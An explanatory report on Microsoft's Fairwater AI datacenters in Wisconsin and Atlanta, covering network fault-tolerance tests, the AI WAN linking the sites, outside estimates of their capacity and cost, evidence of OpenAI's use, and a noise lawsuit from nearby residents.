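Upper-tier switches needed rebooting four times during a 75,000-GPU job. Araujo and colleagues show one case in detail, in which a switch had stopped forwarding packets but still appeared to be running. Conventional routing can miss this fault. The switch dropped about 580,000 packets and affected around a quarter of the connections. Throughput dipped briefly until the network cards switched to other paths, and the reboot itself did not affect it. OpenAI says its operators no longer coordinate such reboots with the teams running the training jobs.

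The engineers also let a 75,000-GPU job start without telling the network cards which links were already broken. Each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute. Within a couple of minutes, losses across the job had fallen below one packet per second per card. Operators have to start large jobs slowly anyway to avoid destabilizing the power grid.

These incidents show that very large jobs can survive failures of this kind. How often jobs still crash is unclear, because Araujo and colleagues write only that "very few" network failures caused a crash and give no crash rates with or without MRC.

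A speed test on 42,000 GPUs of cluster B reached up to 92 gigabytes per second per network card, out of a nominal 100. Each server exchanged large messages with one neighbor, which is easier on a network than many GPUs sending to the same destination.

The companies had no large cluster on which to run both RoCE and MRC, so they compared the two directly on the much smaller cluster C, which has 64 AMD GPUs with 400-gigabit network cards. RoCE ran on one plane and MRC on four, with the same hardware and total bandwidth. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of MRC and the multi-plane design.

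One test was an all-reduce, in which the GPUs combine their results and each receives the total. With large messages, RoCE on one connection generally reached only half the possible throughput because transfers collided. Spreading the data over 16 connections helped, but a single MRC connection was still faster. The engineers then discarded packets at random. With 0.1 percent of packets lost, MRC barely slowed down on large messages, while RoCE performed poorly. At 1 percent, RoCE was close to unusable and MRC reached about a third of the intended speed.

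RoCE did better when every GPU sent data to all the others. Collisions mattered less because so many connections were active at once, and a loss of 0.1 percent hardly slowed RoCE when messages were large. MRC was still faster at every message size, but the size of its advantage on 50,000 GPUs is unknown.

Microsoft links one benchmark result to Fairwater, the training run of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 racks. azinheidarshenas and colleagues also ran it on 112 racks, with the same amount of work per GPU. A training step took 1.273 seconds on 112 racks and 1.271 seconds on 128, so the extra racks caused no slowdown. But the larger run used only 14 percent more GPUs, 8,192 in total, and the network is designed for many times that number.

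MRC is still vulnerable to a failure of the transceiver on the network card. In the four-plane design, all four of a card's links run through one transceiver. If it fails even briefly, the card loses every path at once, its connections break and the job can't continue. Araujo and colleagues have seen this happen in large training jobs, though rarely, and suggest that a different optical design might prevent it. In a test on cluster B, the engineers cut four of a card's eight links, as the failure of a shared transceiver could, and the transfer continued at about half speed. A card with its links divided between two transceivers might therefore survive the loss of one.

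### The AI WAN between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft's AI WAN (wide area network) consists of dedicated fiber-optic lines between its AI datacenters. It connects the two Fairwater sites to each other, to older AI supercomputers and to the rest of Azure, and will eventually include the Fairwater sites now under construction. Microsoft spreads the sites out because of where land and power are available. Wu and Dosi, who work on Microsoft's networks, expect single jobs to need more GPUs than one datacenter can hold.

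Microsoft says the network has 120,000 miles of fiber, but its descriptions differ on how much of that is new. It first wrote of more than 120,000 "new fiber miles" in one year. In a longer account, it says that some of the fiber is newly built and some was acquired years ago and repurposed. The routes are probably much shorter than 120,000 miles, because telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. For example, one 700-mile cable with 144 strands would count as 100,800 fiber miles.

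The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Light in a fiber needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover that distance, over 800 times as long as the 6.5 microseconds a message takes within a cluster. If a packet goes missing, the sender needs at least about 11 milliseconds to find out. Splitting individual layers of a model between the sites would be impractical, because the GPUs would have to wait out the delay between sites at every layer.

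A more practical approach is to keep a complete copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. The sites would then need to combine their results only once per step. For a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, each site would send 810 gigabytes to the other. Sending that much within a 1.27-second step takes about 5.1 terabits per second in each direction. Seven of Fairwater's network cards can send data at that rate, and modern long-distance fiber can carry it. But Microsoft has not disclosed the AI WAN's capacity, and it designed the linked sites for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which would require exchanging far more data.

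The connection also has to be steady. Filsfils and Lu explain that this is harder between datacenters than inside one because capacity is scarcer, the layout is less regular, and some links are likely to fail together, such as when several fibers share a trench. MRC depends on many interchangeable paths. Handley told Fierce Network that MRC works within a datacenter and between nearby buildings but isn't designed for wide area networks.

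The AI WAN can be useful even if no training run ever spans both the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. One site could train a model while the other generates synthetic data for it, which requires much less coordination. Microsoft aims to train new models across both sites and says this can take weeks instead of several months, but no measured result of such a run is public.

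## The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites and OpenAI's use of them

Microsoft introduced its Wisconsin datacenter as the first Fairwater site in September 2025, but the Atlanta datacenter started running about six months before it.

### How the two sites were built

QTS built the Atlanta datacenter, and Microsoft is the tenant. Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in April 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Microsoft says the site began operating in October 2025. Fairwater buildings come in pairs, and Epoch AI counts the first pair as operational from mid-October and estimates that the second became operational on 14 June 2026. A month before that date, equipment still lay around one of the new buildings, which Epoch took as a sign that engineers were still commissioning it. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know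 whether Microsoft will occupy them.

Crews began preparing the Wisconsin site in the summer of 2023. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* dates the first foundations to November of that year and gives late 2026 as the original target for finishing the buildings. Microsoft started up the equipment in April 2026 and declared the datacenter complete and fully operational on 23 June, about six months early (Microsoft, 2026). Nearly 550 people work there full time.

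A second datacenter next door has taken longer. Construction paused in January 2025, and Microsoft scheduled new foundation and steel work to start that November. It now expects to finish in 2028. Epoch AI puts the opening in February 2027, based partly on a Microsoft spokesperson's statement from March 2025. Microsoft's own date is more reliable because it is newer and first-hand.

In January 2026, Mount Pleasant's village board approved plans for up to 15 more datacenters, which Microsoft could build over the next decade, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* lists nine of 580,000 square feet each and six of 568,000. In July, Microsoft announced about eight weeks of soil hauling to prepare for future development.

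Epoch projects that the Wisconsin site will have 2,263 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to computing equipment, in the second quarter of 2028. That would be six times its current estimate. The projection depends on nine more buildings opening by May 2028, because Epoch assumes that each will take two years from the grading it saw in May 2026. The first datacenter took 33 months from land clearing to startup, and Microsoft doesn't expect even the second one before 2028, so the 2,263 MW figure is more useful as an estimate of the site's eventual size than as a forecast for 2028.

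### Estimating capacity from the outside

Microsoft has not published the power or the number of GPUs at either site. Epoch AI estimates both from satellite images, permits and company statements. The chips use so much power that they need large outdoor cooling equipment, which is visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. The group then divides that figure by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting, to get the IT power.

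At a Google datacenter in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, it gave 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch had mistaken air-cooled units for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size. The current Wisconsin estimate relies instead on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings. For Atlanta, Epoch uses its cooling model and drone images.

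Epoch converts power into computing capacity by assuming a type of chip, here the Blackwell GPU in GB200 racks. It expresses this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's earlier H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed with eight-bit numbers. The first four rows below are Epoch's estimates from July 2026, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Atlanta | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
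| IT power | 636 MW | 369 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 769,000 | 446,000 |
| Peak eight-bit operations per second | 1.52 × 10²¹ | 8.82 × 10²⁰ |
| Capital cost | $24.1 billion | $14.0 billion |
| GPUs, calculated from power | 327,000 | 190,000 |
| GPUs, calculated from peak speed | 304,000 | 176,000 |

The estimate from power uses Microsoft's figure of 140 kW per rack. At that rate, 369 MW in Wisconsin would supply about 2,600 racks, which would hold 190,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. The estimate from speed divides 8.82 × 10²⁰ operations per second by one GPU's eight-bit peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵, which gives 176,000 GPUs.

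The two results are close, but they don't confirm each other, because Epoch derived the peak speed from the same 369 MW. The calculations differ only in the power per GPU, which is 1.94 kilowatts based on Microsoft's rack figure and 2.09 kilowatts as implied by Epoch's method. Epoch's figure is higher because it includes an allowance for computing equipment outside the GPU racks.

Both also assume that every rack is a GB200. The newer GB300 uses more power per GPU, and if Wisconsin had only GB300 racks, Epoch's formula would give about 150,000 GPUs. The uncertainty in the power estimate matters more. Epoch says its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Wisconsin, that gives a range of 126,000 to 247,000 GPUs.

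Two other published power figures for the Wisconsin datacenter are similar. Lockwood gives 450 MW. Epoch normally adds 20 percent to the IT power of a large cloud company's datacenter to cover cooling and other overhead, which would bring 369 MW to 443 MW. A lawsuit against Microsoft cites 337.6 MW from a press report. Microsoft says only that each Fairwater datacenter connects "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. Epoch's estimate for Atlanta fits that description, but its central estimate for Wisconsin is slightly below 200,000.

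### Microsoft's two superlatives

When Microsoft presented the Wisconsin datacenter in September 2025, it promised ten times the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer. It didn't specify the number format, which greatly affects the comparison. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. AI models can use much shorter numbers, which chips process many times faster.

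El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the list at the time with 1.74 exaflops, measured with 64-bit numbers. Epoch estimates 882 exaflops for Wisconsin with eight-bit numbers, which is about 500 times as much, so Microsoft's "ten times" is very unlikely to come from comparing those two kinds of figures. With 64-bit numbers on both sides, 176,000 GPUs at 40 teraflops each would reach 7 exaflops at most, or four times El Capitan's score.

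Comparing the two machines at eight-bit precision does give a factor of ten. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD processors with a combined eight-bit peak of roughly 87 exaflops, a tenth of Epoch's estimate for Wisconsin. Microsoft may well have calculated its figure this way. If so, the claim is plausible for AI work, but it doesn't mean Fairwater is ten times as fast at the simulations El Capitan was built for.

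In June 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Wisconsin was "home to the world's most powerful supercomputer". Wisconsin's power capacity, 369 MW, is far below that of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, puts a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW. xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site 824 MW. Microsoft's Atlanta site also has much more capacity than Wisconsin. According to Epoch, Atlanta's second pair of buildings opened nine days before Smith's statement. Wisconsin ranks first in Epoch's list of planned sites, ahead of New Carlisle, which is projected to reach 1,925 MW.

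Smith's claim could still hold in a narrower sense. A supercomputer is usually a set of processors that can work on one job, and a large site can contain several. Epoch warns that operators may divide a datacenter among many users and tasks. If each pair of buildings in Atlanta is a separate cluster, Wisconsin would be Microsoft's largest single cluster, with 446,000 H100-equivalents compared with 388,000 in the first Atlanta pair and 381,000 in the second. Whether it is the world's largest depends on how xAI, Amazon and Oracle connect their chips. Colossus 2 is the most obvious rival, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that it would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Microsoft has not published a cluster size or a benchmark that would settle the question.

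### What the sites cost

Microsoft estimates that it will have spent $4.7 billion on datacenter construction in Wisconsin between 2024 and 2028. Epoch's figure for the first datacenter alone is $14 billion. Most of the difference is computing hardware. Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. For the first datacenter's 369 MW, that comes to $9.6 billion of hardware and $4.4 billion of construction.

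Epoch's $4.4 billion construction estimate and Microsoft's $4.7 billion are close but cover different things. Microsoft counts only money spent locally, and its total runs to 2028, so it should include much of the second datacenter. Epoch's estimate is more comparable to the $3.3 billion that Microsoft announced for the first datacenter in 2024 (w.media, *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*, 2026), and is a third higher. Epoch applies the same rate per gigawatt everywhere, regardless of local wages, land prices or tax breaks.

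Epoch has also lowered that rate, from $44 billion per gigawatt in November 2025 to $38 billion now. The change is enough to explain most of the drop in its projected cost for the completed Wisconsin site, from more than $100 billion to $85.7 billion over the same period.

Microsoft didn't disclose what the Atlanta datacenter cost, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). At Epoch's rates, construction would account for about $7.6 billion of the $24.1 billion. QTS presumably paid for much of the construction and recovers the money through Microsoft's rent.

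### The evidence that OpenAI uses Fairwater

The best evidence that OpenAI uses these racks at Fairwater is its May 2026 post on MRC, in which it says it trains frontier models on its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those at Fairwater. OpenAI doesn't say which models it trained there, on how many GPUs, or at which of the two sites. Wisconsin had started up only weeks before the post, so any large training runs that OpenAI had completed at Fairwater by then were probably in Atlanta.

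When Microsoft opened the Atlanta datacenter, it wrote that the network linking its AI datacenters would support OpenAI, Microsoft's AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants.

NVIDIA has named OpenAI models that used GB200 NVL72 racks, but not the sites where they ran. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, entirely on these racks and also serves it from them. For GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, OpenAI used both GB200 racks and older Hopper systems, the generation that includes the H100. Neither model can have been trained in Wisconsin, because that site was not yet running. They could have been trained in Atlanta, or in Abilene, where Oracle operates the same type of rack for OpenAI.

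The evidence for GPT-5.5 has the same limitation. NVIDIA says the model runs on GB200 racks, which means OpenAI uses them to answer users' requests. NVIDIA is vaguer about training. It says the two companies jointly brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, that this cluster completed several large training runs, and that GPT-5.5 is "the product of that infrastructure". Such a cluster needs about 1,400 racks. The first pair of buildings in Atlanta could hold it, since Epoch's figures give them room for about 150,000 GPUs. Abilene is larger and could hold it too, and NVIDIA doesn't say where the cluster is.

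Epoch lists OpenAI as a "likely" user of both Fairwater sites. This adds little to OpenAI's own statement, because satellite images can't show who rents the GPUs. Epoch acknowledges that such arrangements are often secret. OpenAI's share of either site is unknown, and so is the split between training and serving models.

Microsoft's own teams are the other confirmed users. SiliconANGLE also lists the French company Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI as customers of the Atlanta datacenter, but gives no source. Microsoft's announcement mentions neither company and refers only to "other leading AI workloads".

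### The noise lawsuit in Wisconsin

On 1 July 2026, a week after Microsoft declared the Wisconsin datacenter complete, three people who live nearby in Sturtevant sued the company in federal court. Their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses Microsoft of private nuisance and negligence. They say a constant hum disturbs their sleep, spoils their evenings outdoors and lowers the value of their homes. They want to represent everyone who lives within a mile and a half of the datacenter, more than a thousand households by their estimate. One of them also mentions bright lights, but the legal claims concern only noise.

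Microsoft acknowledges a humming sound from its Mount Pleasant datacenter and traces it to cooling fans that ran at high speed during startup (*Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter*, 2026). The company says it didn't expect the hum to travel so far and that the noise is within the limits of the local ordinance.

The plaintiffs reasonably argue that meeting the ordinance proves little. Most noise ordinances use A-weighted decibels, which give low frequencies less weight, so a deep hum can meet the limit and still bother people. Their further argument, that much of the noise is infrasound, is weaker, because infrasound is generally too low in pitch to hear and the neighbors describe a hum that they hear clearly. The complaint relies on general figures for datacenter noise and includes no measurements from the plaintiffs' homes.

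The two sides also disagree about whether Microsoft has fixed the problem. In mid-April, the company began adjusting the fans by hand and expected this to address the complaints by 20 April. On 26 April, a resident told the state's environmental regulator about a noise like a parked freight train, which she had first noticed in February and heard around the clock. On 18 June, two weeks before the lawsuit, Microsoft wrote that its measures had "fully resolved the issue", citing several neighbors and independent monitoring.

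In its update of 20 July, Microsoft said short-term work on the noise was continuing and didn't mention the lawsuit. In April and June it had promised to install additional sound-reducing parts, but in July it committed only to evaluating them.

Facilities Dive still described the case as a proposed class action in late August and counted at least half a dozen lawsuits filed in 2026 over datacenter noise.
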